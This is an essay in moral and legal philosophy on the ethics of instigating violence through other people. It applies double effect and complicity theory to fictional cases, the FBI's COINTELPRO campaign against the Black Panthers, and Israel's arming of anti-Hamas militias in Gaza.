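Killing gangsters to be rid of them looks eliminative, since Personville would have been better off without them. But the detective also uses Thaler as a weapon against Noonan. He expects Noonan's death to make Pete's men attack Thaler, because Pete has threatened to attack anyone who starts shooting. Noonan is therefore both an obstacle he wants removed and a means of starting the next fight. Even if Noonan was liable to be killed for the threat he posed, he was not necessarily liable to be used against someone else.

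The death of a boxer named Ike Bush is a clearer example of opportunistic harm. Bush has agreed to lose a fight that the gamblers have bet on. The detective, who wants to stir up trouble, threatens to expose Bush's part in an old robbery unless he wins. Bush wins, and someone in the crowd throws a knife into his neck while he is still in the ring. Bush was no obstacle to cleaning up Personville, and the detective did not want him dead. But the detective forced him into a dangerous position because it was useful, which is enough for Quinn to count the harm as opportunistic.

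### When the direct agent does nothing wrong

An instigator's moral status differs most from a direct agent's when the direct agent is innocent, but the gangsters who do the killing in these stories are all guilty of something.

Suppose Carver wants Hobbs dead. He knows that Marsh keeps a loaded shotgun and would fire it only to save his own life. Carver forges the letter about the dog, and Hobbs goes next door with an axe to kill Marsh. Marsh cannot escape and shoots him dead. Marsh acts permissibly. Hobbs is responsible for a deadly attack that nothing could justify, so on McMahan's account he is liable to be killed and Marsh does not wrong him.

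It may then seem that Carver has done nothing wrong either. Complicity requires another person's wrong, and Marsh has committed none. Hobbs hardly looks like a victim, since he had no right to complain about the shot. Ferzan discusses a similar puzzle from Claire Finkelstein and Leo Katz about people who provoke attacks on themselves. If the only result is the death of a man who was wrongly trying to kill someone, it is hard to say what the provoker did wrong.

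Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, bases liability on the earlier act that created the conditions for the defense. He imagines a man who starts a forest fire to have an excuse to burn his enemy's farm as a firebreak. Once the fire threatens a town, burning the farm is the right thing to do, and the law should not discourage anyone from doing it. Robinson would therefore treat the burning as justified but hold the man liable for intentionally destroying the farm, because he started the fire for that purpose. The man would be just as liable if a stranger burned the farm.

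Another of Robinson's examples is very close to Carver's. A man writes to someone with a violent temper, falsely claiming to have that person's stolen watch. He expects an attack and plans to kill the attacker in self-defence. Robinson is inclined to call this murder, or at least attempted murder.

On this approach, Carver's guilt does not depend on Marsh's. Robinson considers the objection that a justified act causes no net harm, so the schemer is guilty only of an attempt. He replies that we should look at the situation before the scheme began. Nothing justified burning the farm until the schemer made it necessary. Likewise, nobody needed to shoot Hobbs until Carver wrote the letter.

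Robinson finds some support in existing law. A Colorado statute made it murder to commit perjury to have an innocent person executed, even though the executioner was only doing his duty. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1970), a shop owner justifiably killed one of several robbers. The California Supreme Court was willing to let another robber face a murder charge, because a confederate had started the gun battle. Robinson thinks reckless homicide would have been the right charge, since the robbers, unlike Carver, risked a death without wanting one.

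The more usual legal rule would not apply to Carver. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, explains that criminal law generally denies a defence to people who contrived it, whereas most theorists would allow the defence and punish the contriving. Carver shot nobody, so needs no plea of self-defence, and it would be absurd to deny one to Marsh, who contrived nothing. Only the theorists' approach can punish an instigator who leaves the killing to someone else.

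### Culpable attackers and deceived ones

Alexander (2013), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, sees no puzzle here because he judges a person's culpability separately at each moment, by the risks the person believes he is creating and his reasons for creating them. What happens later does not affect his culpability. Carver is therefore culpable, if at all, when he leaves the letter, even if Hobbs throws it away unread.

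How culpable he is depends on how the letter affects Hobbs. In the western *Shane*, a hired gunman taunts a farmer into drawing and then kills him. Alexander thinks the gunman may defend himself if the farmer's response is a culpable attack, because the attacker is then the worse of the two. But if the gunman had pretended to draw, and the farmer had drawn in fear of his life, the gunman would have committed intentional homicide. He would have put an innocent man in a position where one of them had to die.

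Suppose Carver's letter convinces Hobbs that Marsh is coming to kill him and that he must strike first. Hobbs's mistake is reasonable, so he is not to blame, and arguably he is not liable to be killed either. Marsh cannot know about the mistake, so he is not to blame for shooting Hobbs. Carver has killed an innocent man and is the only person at fault. The claim that a blameless killing involves no wrong is plainly false in this version.

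The claim is more plausible when Hobbs is a culpable attacker. Alexander describes a woman who walks through Central Park at night with a gun, intending to shoot anyone who tries to rape her. She is not culpable. If she hopes for the chance to shoot someone, perhaps she is, but less so than her attacker. He also compares such provocation to police stings. But Carver arranged an attack on someone else, Marsh, while the woman risks being attacked herself.

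### What the instigator does, and to whom

Marsh is the obvious victim. He might have died, and now he has to live with having killed his neighbour. Carver also used him opportunistically, since his plan depended on a man with a shotgun being at the other end of Hobbs's walk. Marsh's shot was justified only because Hobbs's attack was unjustified, and Carver deliberately brought about that attack. The wrong that Carver can share in is therefore Hobbs's attack, not Marsh's shot. Carver might escape conviction as an accomplice to attempted murder because he wanted the attack to fail, much as Wilson wanted the theft to fail, but Marsh's complaint against him would be no weaker.

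Carver may also wrong Hobbs, though this is less clear because Hobbs could have stayed at home. Hobbs forfeited his right not to be shot by Marsh in self-defence, but he did not necessarily forfeit every claim against Carver. He was threatening nobody when Carver wrote the letter, and Carver could have kept both neighbours safe by doing nothing. Hobbs can accept blame for the attack and still object that Carver set out to get him killed.

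Ferzan's work on provocation helps explain this objection. She argues that someone who knowingly and unjustifiably risks provoking an attack on himself loses the right to fight back, even though the attack remains wrong. In an example she takes from an American judge, a white supremacist shouts abuse at the funeral of a civil rights leader and shoots the mourners who rush at him. Alexander disagrees about who may fight back, but their dispute does not affect Marsh, who provoked nobody.

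Ferzan's reason for condemning vigilantes does apply to Carver. In the film *Death Wish*, Charles Bronson's character poses as an easy victim so that he can shoot the muggers who attack him. Ferzan compares this to entrapment. Most people are lucky enough never to meet the situation that would bring out the worst in them, and the vigilante changes that luck so that he can judge the result. He also takes over the state's job of judge and executioner. Carver does the same thing, except that he has Marsh do the shooting. Ferzan allows that her objection might need rethinking where there is no well-functioning legal order, so it is weaker against the detective, because the state's judge and executioner would have had to work with Noonan.

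She also argues that someone who provokes an attack on an innocent third party must try to stop it. Iago, for example, would have had a duty to protect Desdemona from Othello, by force if necessary. Carver must therefore run after Hobbs or telephone Marsh, even though that means abandoning his plan.

The article *Contrived Self-Defense* returns to gangsters. Mike wants to kill Don, a bad-tempered member of a rival gang who always carries a gun. He provokes Don, waits for him to draw, and shoots him. The article argues that Mike's shot is both permissible, because Don's response far exceeds the provocation, and wrong, because it is a planned murder. It cites Daniel Farrell's principle that if a person's wrongful conduct forces someone else to choose between harming him and being harmed, justice allows the harm to fall on him unless it is wildly disproportionate. Lisa Hecht objects that a provoker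 shares responsibility for the attack and should have to defend himself with less force than an innocent victim could use.

It seems strange to call one man's single shot both permissible and wrong. Carver's case is less strange because the permissible shot is Marsh's and the wrongful scheme is Carver's. Farrell's principle might even apply to Carver himself, who also knowingly made harm to someone unavoidable. If Carver had been standing in the doorway and Marsh could have saved himself only by pushing him into the path of the axe, the principle would seem to allow it.

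The gang leaders in Personville are in a different position from Marsh. After the conference, Starkey says of Thaler, "It's me or him", and he may be right. But both men helped make the situation this dangerous, and Starkey plans to strike first. The detective has given them reason to fear each other, but this doesn't give either man a right to kill.

### Changing the motive and keeping the letter

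Suppose that Hobbs has already picked up the axe without any help from Carver. Carver sees him and phones Marsh to warn him, hoping that Marsh will shoot Hobbs. Carver's motive is as bad as before, but the call is permissible and probably his duty. Now suppose that Carver does send the letter, but with a better motive. He believes that Hobbs will murder his own wife that weekend, and the police have refused to come. He is still sending a man with an axe to the house of a neighbour who has not agreed to it.

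Robinson would let some people who provoke attacks plead justification. His example is an intelligence agent who provokes a spy into attacking him, and kills the spy to stop him from leaving with information that will lead to nuclear war. But Robinson also holds that whether conduct is justified depends on whether it does more good than harm, whatever the person's state of mind. On that view, an agent who had always hated the spy would be as justified as one who cared only about preventing the war. Carver's letter would also be justified, whatever the motive, if the danger to Hobbs's wife was real and nothing less drastic could save her.

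## The FBI's campaign to set Black Panthers and rivals against each other

Carver's forged letter has real counterparts in the FBI's files. In the late 1960s, FBI agents wrote letters and drew cartoons under false names, hoping to turn armed rivals against the Black Panther Party, a revolutionary black organisation founded in California in 1966. Officials said they were trying to prevent violence. The mailings were part of COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", a series of secret operations against American political groups between 1956 and 1971. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated these operations and in April 1976 published *The FBI's Covert Action Program to Destroy the Black Panther Party*, which reproduces many of the FBI's memoranda.

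### The feud in southern California

The Panthers' main rival in southern California was US, a black nationalist organisation led by Ron Karenga. The two groups were dangerous to each other before the FBI acted. In early November 1968, FBI informants reported that people in each group were talking about killing members of the other. On 25 November the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, told fourteen field offices that the groups were in a state of gang warfare, with "attendant threats of murder and reprisals". To exploit the conflict, he asked the offices for "imaginative and hard-hitting" measures to cripple the Panthers.

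On 17 January 1969, members of the rival group US killed two Panthers, Alprentice "Bunchy" Carter and John Huggins, after a meeting at the University of California in Los Angeles. On 20 February the FBI's San Diego office asked permission to send Panthers insulting cartoons that looked like the work of US, and it mailed the first one in early March. The cartoons therefore cannot have caused these two deaths, although Hoover had issued his order more than seven weeks before the killings.

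In mid-March, US members critically wounded a Panther in Los Angeles, but in San Diego the feud seemed to be cooling. On 27 March the local Panther leader, Walter Wallace, told US members that his branch would not hold a grudge over Carter and Huggins. The same day, the FBI's San Diego office asked headquarters to approve three more cartoons. On 2 April the two groups met again, showed no weapons and tried to talk out their differences. The office learned of this and mailed the cartoons anyway. On 4 April, Panthers chased US members away from a rally in a park, and US members then broke into a Panther meeting and roughed up a woman.

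The head of the San Diego office reported that the cartoons had caused the clash in the park, but the office's memoranda give some reason to doubt this. In the memorandum that made the claim, he also wrote that US members were furious with the Panthers for calling them "pork chops", an insult that had appeared in the Panthers' real newspaper. A month later he passed on a report that Panthers who had received the cartoons blamed US first, but thought the CIA or the FBI might have sent them.

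On 23 May a US member killed a Panther named John Savage. On 14 August, according to the Panthers, US gunmen wounded two more, and the next day US members killed Sylvester Bell in San Diego. Two weeks later someone bombed the US office there, and the FBI suspected the Panthers. After Bell's death the FBI's San Diego office considered another cartoon, hoping it would "assist in the continuance of the rift". It also told headquarters that it could not credit any specific action with the shootings and beatings, but that "a substantial amount of the unrest is directly attributable to this program".

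In November the office forged a letter to Karenga from a supposed follower, drawing his attention to an attack on him in the Panther newspaper and thinking he might retaliate. The Committee wrote in its report on the Panthers that FBI files do not indicate whether the letter led to violence, but in a companion report, *COINTELPRO* (1976), it wrote that the office had reported an assault on a Panther newspaper seller as a result. In early and mid-December the office was still telling headquarters that it had seen no results.

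By February 1970 the San Diego chapter no longer existed. The FBI's informants there blamed arrests, members' suspicions that others were informers, and trouble over money. In May the Los Angeles office reported that the Panthers there were too frightened of US for the FBI to provoke them into a fight. It planned instead to tell US when and where Panthers would gather, and so "grant nature the opportunity to take her due course".

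### The letter to Jeff Fort

In Chicago the FBI tried to use the Blackstone Rangers, a heavily armed street gang led by Jeff Fort, against the Panthers. The Panthers wanted the Rangers as allies, but in December 1968 Fort was resisting. On 16 December the Chicago office proposed telling him anonymously that two Panther leaders had been disparaging him. The office thought this would strengthen his refusal and might also lead him to take "active steps" to get even.

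Two days later, according to one report, a Ranger shot a Panther. That night about thirty Panthers went to the Rangers' headquarters, where Fort had about a hundred followers display their guns. He then met with Fred Hampton and Bobby Rush, who led the Chicago Panthers, to discuss joining forces. Each side wanted to absorb the other, and by the end of the month the talks had failed. In January the Chicago office reported "enmity and distrust" between the groups, each of which had warned the other off its territory.

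The office then proposed a stronger letter to Fort, signed "A black brother you don't know". Its fictional writer told Fort that the Panthers blamed him for blocking them, that "there's supposed to be a hit out for you", and "I know what I'd do if I was you." The office hoped that Fort would retaliate in a way that could disrupt the Panthers or lead to "reprisals against" their leadership. It had considered sending the Panthers a matching letter about a Ranger plot but decided against it, mainly because it thought the Panthers were less prone to violence than the Rangers. Hoover approved the letter to Fort on 30 January 1969.

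The Committee found no evidence linking the letter to later clashes. Rush told its staff that armed Panthers had confronted the Rangers that April because William O'Neal, a Panther who was secretly an FBI informant, claimed that Rangers had shot a Panther and insisted on retaliation. The Committee could not confirm this. On 4 December that year, police working for the county prosecutor, not the Rangers, killed Hampton in a raid on his apartment, using a floor plan that O'Neal had given the FBI. *The Assassination of Fred Hampton* (Taylor and Elson, 2009) tells that story from the side of the Panthers, whom Taylor had represented as a lawyer.

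### What officials said they wanted

Preventing violence was one of the FBI's written goals for its operations against black nationalist groups. According to the Committee's companion report, every FBI witness who gave a deposition said his programme was meant to deter violence. The supervisor of the black nationalist programme said smaller groups would commit less violence. James Adams, a senior official in the FBI's Intelligence Division, told the Committee in November 1975 that "none of our programs have contemplated violence". He said the FBI's instructions prohibited violence, and that headquarters had rejected some proposals because they could have led to someone being harmed.

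Headquarters did turn down some proposals. In June 1969 the San Diego office wanted to leave bags of overloaded pistol ammunition outside the offices of both groups to ruin any gun that fired it. The office argued that this might save a life if someone used the ammunition in an attempted assassination. Headquarters refused because it could not control what happened to the bags, and added that innocent children might find them and get hurt. In 1970 it rejected a plan to send a Panther official a letter from an imaginary hired killer, because the letter might break a federal extortion law and embarrass the FBI. Headquarters did not give danger to the Panthers as a reason in either case.

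The Committee said it had been "unable to establish a direct link" between any particular FBI effort and any particular act of violence, because the Panthers often lived among violent people. But it had no doubt that high officials wanted violent confrontations and approved tactics meant to produce them. These findings are compatible, since the memoranda are much better evidence of what officials hoped for than of what their mailings caused. Field offices had to report "tangible results" to headquarters, which gave them a reason to take credit for fights that might have happened anyway.

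Besides preventing violence, the FBI wanted to stop black nationalist groups from forming a coalition, gaining respectability or finding a "messiah" who could unite them. The Committee concluded that much of COINTELPRO rested on an unstated belief that the FBI should protect the existing social and political order. But if every official involved had sincerely wanted to reduce violence, their motives would have been far better than Iago's or those of the US members who did the killing.

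### Double effect, condition by condition

Traditional double effect requires that the act not be wrong in itself. If lying is always wrong, the forged letter and the cartoons fail that condition. The Los Angeles plan of May 1970 is a better test, because it may have required only that agents tell US truthfully where the Panthers would be. Aquinas's rule against inducing others to sin might still forbid this, depending on whether giving a violent man directions amounts to inducing him. The office was counting on US members to decide to attack, although its phrase about giving nature an opportunity suggests that it was merely removing an obstacle.

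Someone who tolerates lies to criminals could still ask whether the officials intended harm. In the Chicago case they fairly clearly did, because the office wrote that it hoped for reprisals against the Panthers' leaders. Its choice of recipient suggests that it meant this literally. If it had wanted only bad feeling, it could just as well have written to the Panthers, but it chose Fort because his gang was more likely to use violence.

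The change between December and January also matters. In December the office could cite a peaceful purpose, since it wanted Fort to keep refusing an alliance. By January, by the office's own account, the alliance had failed and the groups distrusted each other. The second letter might still have kept them from reconciling, but unlike the first, it described a murder plot.

The intended harm would also have been the means to the good. According to the supervisor, the programme reduced violence by making groups smaller and weaker. In Chicago, retaliation by the Rangers was supposed to weaken the Panthers. If Fort had thrown the letter away, the plan would have failed, just as a terror bomber's plan fails if every civilian reaches a shelter.

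The rule about free and informed acts may stop a court from saying that the instigator caused a death. But double effect depends on what he was aiming at, so it makes no difference here that someone else would do the harm. A terror bomber who radios the position of a crowded shelter to a vengeful ally intends the deaths as much as one who drops the bomb himself.

The officials proposed to reduce violence by encouraging it, so for the campaign to be proportionate, they also needed good reason to expect that it would prevent more violence than it provoked. The mailings could start a fight fairly quickly, but any benefit depended on the long-term effects of a smaller party. A feud also tends to produce retaliation from both sides, as the bombing of the US Organization's office may show. When the San Diego chapter collapsed, the informants attributed this to arrests, suspicion and money rather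 than the feud, which suggests that the violence wasn't needed even for the FBI's own purposes.

FBI supervisors weighed harm against what they called the "greater good", but the Committee's examples suggest they did so crudely. George Moore, who headed the section responsible for black groups, testified about another dangerous technique, falsely labelling a group member a police informer. He said he was sure nobody had died as a result in his area. Asked whether that was luck or planning, he replied, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure."

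An instigator must also consider the harm he does to the direct agents. Savage's killer became responsible for a death and exposed himself to a long prison sentence. The San Diego office had tried to inflame the feud, then used its informants to identify a suspect, whom prosecutors later charged with murder. Handing him over was right, but his ruined life is one of the harms of a successful provocation. Accounts of double effect that mention only the victim omit this harm.

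Some of the intended victims may have posed threats that made them liable to defensive harm, but the mailings were a poor way to single those people out, and the members of the US Organization were not defending anyone.

The officials' good motive therefore makes little moral difference. It is relevant to proportion because it draws attention to the violence they might prevent, but proportion depends on the benefit they could reasonably expect, not how much they wanted it. An official who sent the same letter out of hatred for the Panthers would violate the ban on intended harm for the same reason as one who sent it out of concern for public safety.

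### Discord and not deaths

An official might answer that he wanted discord, not deaths. If Fort had threatened Hampton, and the Panthers had spent the spring guarding their leaders instead of recruiting, the letter would have worked without anyone dying. This defence exploits the problem of closeness, which came up in the watch version of Carver's story. A person can call more of the resulting harm a side effect if he is allowed to describe his aim more narrowly.

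In 1967 Philippa Foot described a party of explorers trapped in a cave with the water rising and a fat man stuck in its mouth. They have a stick of dynamite, and could claim that they intend only to blow him out of the opening and that his death is an unfortunate side effect. Foot thought that accepting this claim would make the doctrine of double effect ridiculous. She saw that anyone who replies that the death is too close to the explosion to count as a side effect must explain what "close" means. In 1981 Jonathan Bennett raised the same problem about the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. The bomber's plan would succeed just as well if they could all get up unharmed afterwards.

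Some defenders of double effect accept these narrow descriptions. John Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle argued in 2001 that people intend only what belongs to the plan they adopt. On their view, a surgeon who saves a mother by crushing the skull of a baby stuck in the birth canal need not intend the baby's death. They can still condemn a killing on other grounds, such as unfairness to the victim. But if the explorers are wrong only because they are unfair, people can't use the ban on intended harm to condemn them, as they had wanted to.

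Even this narrow view does not help the Chicago office much, because its written plan included reprisals. The office may not have planned on a death, but the doctrine of double effect restricts any intended harm, including a beating. At most, the defence reduces what the office intended from killing to assault.

If every certain result counted as intended, the explorers would intend the death they cause, but so would the tactical bomber, who is certain that civilians will die. That would erase the distinction the doctrine is supposed to draw. It would also clear the FBI completely, since nobody could be certain what Fort would do.

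FitzPatrick suggested in 2006 that the relevant question is whether the harm is a further effect of what the agent intends or part of what it consists in. Blowing a man to pieces is killing him, whereas a rockfall set off by the blast would be a further effect. The tactical bomber destroys a factory, which does not consist in anyone's death. The distinction fits both examples well but is harder to apply to slower deaths. If a gunman intends a wound and the victim dies of it a week later, the wound caused the death, so the gunman could apparently still call the death a side effect.

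FitzPatrick's idea helps with the San Diego cartoons, which are harder to judge than the Chicago letter. When the office asked for them in February, it wrote only that it wanted Panthers to think US despised them. Contempt does not consist in violence, so an official could have intended Panthers to feel despised without intending violence, though after the killings of Carter and Huggins he should have known the risk. But the "rift" that the office hoped in August to continue, after Bell's death, consisted largely of beatings, shootings and threats. It is hard to see how anyone could want that rift to continue without wanting more of them.

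Quinn's version of the doctrine depends on whether an agent makes use of the victims' involvement, not on whether he wants them harmed, so applying it would not require such careful reading of the memoranda. The FBI wanted both groups in the feud and expected to gain from it, so any harm that the cartoons helped to cause would count against the FBI even if it wanted only discord. John Martin Fischer, Mark Ravizza and David Copp objected in 1993 that closeness is a problem for Quinn too, because an agent can describe the involvement he wants as narrowly as he can describe the harm. An official might say that he needed the Panthers only to read a cartoon. That seems a weak excuse, since their reading it was useless to him unless they then quarrelled with US.

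Quinn's test also applies to many milder acts, such as a mailing that breaks up a friendship between two activists. He can accept this because he does not forbid such acts absolutely, but he then has to use proportion to separate the serious cases from the trivial ones.

The best evidence of a person's intention is often what they do when events change. Bratman's bomber who aims to kill the children has to follow them if the school moves. When the San Diego groups began to make peace, the FBI's office there sent more cartoons, but someone who wanted only discord would have done the same. The Los Angeles memorandum of 1970 is stronger evidence that the FBI wanted more than discord. The Panthers there were frightened, avoided their rivals and took precautions, so the Los Angeles office had already achieved considerable discord and disruption. It treated their caution as an obstacle and looked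 for another way to bring the two groups into contact.

### Complicity without a proved contribution

The Committee could not trace any particular attack to the FBI, which makes it difficult to say that the officials were complicit in one. Gardner holds that accomplices always contribute causally to the principal's wrong. If he is right, the San Diego agents were complicit in Bell's killing only if their mailings influenced his killers. Nobody knows whether the mailings did, so the agents may have been accomplices to murder without anyone, including themselves, being able to tell.

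In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) argues that complicity does not depend on this unknown fact. It is enough, in his view, that someone intentionally gave help or encouragement of a kind that could have contributed to the crime. He relies partly on an 1894 Alabama case about a judge named Tally, whose brothers-in-law were hunting a man called Ross. When a relative of Ross's sent a telegram to warn him, Tally wired the telegraph operator not to deliver it, and the brothers-in-law killed Ross. The court held that it was enough if Tally had deprived Ross of "a single chance of life", even if Ross might never have used that chance. Kutz agrees that Tally was an accomplice but denies that this reasoning establishes causation. If Ross would have died anyway, Tally removed a possible escape without affecting the death.

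Encouragement is even harder to trace, because people often cannot say what made them act. According to Kutz, the common law requires only that the person who commits the crime be aware of the encouragement. Someone who shouts "shoot him!" at a gunman is an accomplice if the gunman hears it, even if he had already decided to shoot, but not if the gunman is deaf.

Kutz still thinks causation is relevant. The law punishes help and encouragement because these kinds of conduct tend to make crimes more likely. Once the law prohibits them, he argues, it need not require proof that they made a difference in each case. He compares this to the law of attempts, which punishes people who try to cause harm and fail. Tally would have been just as dangerous, and just as committed to the killing, if a broken wire had stopped his message. He would then have escaped liability at common law, but the Model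 Penal Code, an influential American draft code, would still treat him as an accomplice.

Suppose Fort read the letter and his gang later attacked Hampton in revenge for the supposed plot. On Kutz's view, the agents who wrote the letter would be complicit even if Fort had already decided to attack. They had told him what they would do in his place, and they hoped he would do it. If he never attacked anyone, they would be guilty at most of an attempt.

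Kutz's view applies less clearly to the killings in San Diego. The cartoons went mainly to Panthers, and US members did the killing. A cartoon that Savage's killer never saw could not have encouraged him, though it might have angered Panthers into doing something that provoked him. If such a remote possibility were enough, the agents would be complicit in every attack in the feud after the first mailing, including attacks that began over a woman, a debt or a real insult in the Panther newspaper. Kutz needs to say how closely an accomplice's act must be connected to a particular crime, because "could have contributed" is too loose a standard on its own.

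The killings of Carter and Huggins came before any cartoon, but Kutz allows for complicity after the fact in some cases. He developed his argument with a focus on American government lawyers whose memoranda excused the torture of prisoners. He thinks they could share responsibility even for torture that had already taken place, because their approval protected the torturers and encouraged more torture. The San Diego office's satisfaction at the bloodshed looks similar, but US members never heard about it. It stayed in the FBI's files, so it couldn't encourage anyone outside the FBI.

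A defender of the causal view can condemn the officials for trying to get people attacked, whatever the result, without calling them accomplices to murder. The disagreement still matters to the victims' families. Bell's relatives might want to know whether the agents helped kill him or were only willing to. Kutz's view could give them an answer without proof that the agents influenced the killing, but that answer would be more about the agents' intentions than about how Bell died. The causal view leaves them with no answer, which may be more honest.

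Katz's *Do We Need a Doctrine of Complicity?* defends the doctrine on different grounds. Katz tests the claim, which Moore also makes, that a good theory of causation would make the doctrine unnecessary, and finds cases of coordination in which only complicity gives the right result. The FBI's campaign somewhat resembles these cases, because many agents each did a small part and perhaps no single part was needed.

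The FBI's contribution is easier to see in one case. An informant in New Haven joined a heated argument among members of a group and took sides to increase the tension. When they started hitting each other, he left, satisfied that he had succeeded. The Committee counted this among at least four assaults that field offices had reported as results of their work. The informant may have exaggerated, and the members might have fought without him, but they were responding to what he said to them in person.

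Headquarters' contribution is also easier to establish. The Chicago office asked permission to write to Fort and sent the letter because Hoover approved it, whereas no one can show how the letter affected what Fort did.

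## Israel's arming of Gaza clans against Hamas

In June 2025, a political opponent of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, revealed that Israel was arming Palestinian clans to fight Hamas. Netanyahu confirmed it the same day and asked what was wrong with it, whereas FBI officials had denied wanting black activists to attack each other. Israel had been at war with Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled the Gaza Strip, since Hamas led the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel. The clans already opposed Hamas and knew who was supplying them, so Israel did not have to forge letters to provoke a conflict.

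### From one gang to five militias

Israel wanted to remove Hamas but did not want the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, to return to Gaza. Early in the war, it reportedly considered letting the clans govern instead (Michaeli, Kubovich and Khoury, 2026, *Le milizie di Gaza al servizio di Israele*, the Italian version of an investigation for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz). The first militia, the Popular Forces, began operating in Israeli-held territory in southern Gaza in about May 2024, according to Arab News' *What do we know about the Israeli-backed Palestinian militias* (2026).

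Its leader was Yasser Abu Shabab, a member of a Bedouin clan. He was in prison before the war and escaped in October 2023, according to The New Arab's *Israel using gang leader Abu Shabab to build Gaza 'collaborator villages'* (2025). Other Palestinians accused him of looting United Nations aid convoys. By mid-2025, he was posting pictures of his men in uniform and presenting himself as a militia leader who protected food deliveries, Hider and Estrin reported for the American broadcaster NPR in *Israel says it’s arming clans to fight Hamas in Gaza* (2025).

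On 5 June 2025 Avigdor Liberman, an opposition politician, said on Israeli radio and television that the government was arming "a group of criminals and felons" identified with Islamic State. *Netanyahu confirms move* reports that he also said the cabinet had not, as far as he knew, approved it. NPR could not substantiate the link to Islamic State. Netanyahu replied in a video, translated by Lazar Berman of The Times of Israel, that Israel had "made use of" clans hostile to Hamas, and that this was "only good" because it saved Israeli soldiers' lives. Ynet's *'No guarantee weapons won't target troops'* reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, ran the operation with Netanyahu's authorisation and handed over dozens to hundreds of handguns and rifles.

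The arrangement soon involved more than rifles. In September 2025, *‘Will blow up in our faces’* (Kubovich, 2025) reported soldiers' testimony that militias were carrying out military operations in exchange for pay and control of territory. A ceasefire that October left the Israeli army holding more than half of Gaza and Hamas the rest. By January 2026 Israel was also giving the militias intelligence and drone cover and treating their wounded in Israeli hospitals, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Israel deploys new Palestinian militias against Hamas* (Kahana, 2026). Ynet described a weekly supply run, made late at night with the headlights off, that delivered food, water, cigarettes and sealed boxes.

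In *Israel's Gaza militia experiment nears its end*, Milshtein (2026) calls Abu Shabab's death in December 2025 an internal assassination. Milshtein, who once headed the Palestinian affairs section of Israeli military intelligence, counted five main groups in August 2026. Together they had at most several thousand members, and all operated in areas under Israeli control.

### The case for the militias and the case against

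Netanyahu's defence is that militiamen can do work, such as searching tunnels, that Israeli soldiers would otherwise have to do. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli security establishment divided on future of armed Bedouin clans in Gaza* quotes security officials who said the clans had inflicted significant casualties on Hamas, helped to guard the ceasefire line and found hidden weapons. On 1 September 2026 militiamen went deep into Hamas's territory and seized a senior Hamas figure, though they needed Israeli ground fire and air strikes to get out, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How are anti-Hamas militias in Gaza operating alongside Israel?* Supporters also hoped that a Palestinian force could challenge Hamas without Israel having to govern Gaza itself.

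The militiamen have their own motives. Milshtein writes that most of them identify with Fatah, Hamas's main Palestinian rival, and once served in the Palestinian Authority's security forces. A source told Ynet that the Rafah clans were more criminal and wanted money. Gazans also have good reasons to fear Hamas. Amnesty International cites a UN commission that counted 249 cases of extrajudicial execution and severe violence in Gaza between August 2024 and January 2026, with at least 108 deaths. Forces affiliated with Hamas were involved in at least 60. In September 2025, a group calling itself the "Joint Operations Room for the Resistance" said it had executed three men in a Gaza City street for collaborating with Israel.

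Militia members and their neighbours are therefore in serious danger. Hamas's security forces have beaten suspected collaborators, sometimes in public, and others have died in unexplained circumstances. A brother of Abu Shabab's successor was killed in June 2026, though Israel National News' *Brother of Gaza militia leader killed in Hamas ambush* (2026) noted conflicting reports about the cause. That August, Hamas was urging ordinary Gazans to kill key figures in the militias, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas calls on Gazans to assassinate key figures in Israeli-backed militias*.

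Critics of the policy point to the militias' treatment of civilians. Michaeli and colleagues, whose investigation appeared in Hebrew in late August 2026, conclude that the groups have become an operational arm of the army and the Shin Bet. An Israeli air force officer told them that he had sat with a Shin Bet agent and followed one militia with an armed drone. He said the men arrived in pick-up trucks, shot at people, looted every building and then set fires. The UN had information that some militiamen coordinated with the army to drive residents from their homes. In May 2026 a researcher at the conflict monitor ACLED told The Guardian, in *Netanyahu orders Israeli army to seize ‘70% of Gaza Strip’* (2026), of "killing, arresting and kidnapping of civilians" who lived near the militias' territory. Israeli officers also worried that the weapons would one day be used against their own soldiers.

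Hamas argues that the militias cause chaos and that it cannot safely disarm while Israel's allies keep their guns. The argument suits Hamas, but militia leaders have given it some support. They told Halabi (2026), in *Will Hamas disarm?*, that members of a disarmed Hamas would face public revenge. One said, "The people will kill them, not us." Another, though a direct agent in this case, tried to act as an instigator by urging Israel to start a new confrontation before its elections.

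At the end of July 2026 the parties agreed on Hamas's disarmament, Israel's withdrawal and a civilian administration (Mroue, 2026, *A high-stakes test for Trump’s Gaza ceasefire board as Hamas disarmament looms*, Associated Press). According to Milshtein, Hamas managed to add a demand that the militias disarm too and that their members never join Gaza's new security forces. A Gaza resident quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli-backed militias in Gaza believe Hamas will not disarm* thought people would hesitate to work with Israel again "for fear of being abandoned". Israeli security officials planned to keep some of the clans under the army's protection, but one predicted that the clans would go back to smuggling once disarmed.

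New groups are still appearing. At the end of November, The Jerusalem Post's *New anti-Hamas Palestinian militia reportedly active in Gaza* described one led by Khaled Abu Musbah, a community activist in Deir al-Balah, inside Hamas's territory. He accuses Hamas of killings, torture and stealing aid, and says he is independent of Israel and of the groups it backs. If he is independent, some Gazans are willing to take up arms against Hamas without Israel's help.

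### Aquinas, Grotius and Vattel on using another's wrong

Netanyahu's phrase "made use of" suggests that the clans were going to fight Hamas anyway and that Israel took advantage of it. NPR translated the same statement as saying that Israel had "activated" the clans, which suggests that Israel prompted them to fight. The choice of verb matters because an old moral rule treats taking advantage of a fight differently from instigating one.

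Aquinas states the rule in an article on moneylending, *Whether it is lawful to borrow money under a condition of usury?* (II-II, 78, 4). He thought charging interest was sinful, so a borrower who agreed to pay it seemed to take part in a sin. He answers that "it is by no means lawful to induce a man to sin", but that one may use another's sin for a good end. A person in need may therefore borrow from someone who already lends at interest for a living, but may not persuade an honest neighbour to charge interest. Aquinas takes a similar example from Augustine, who allowed a Christian to rely on a pagan's oath by false gods but not to ask for one.

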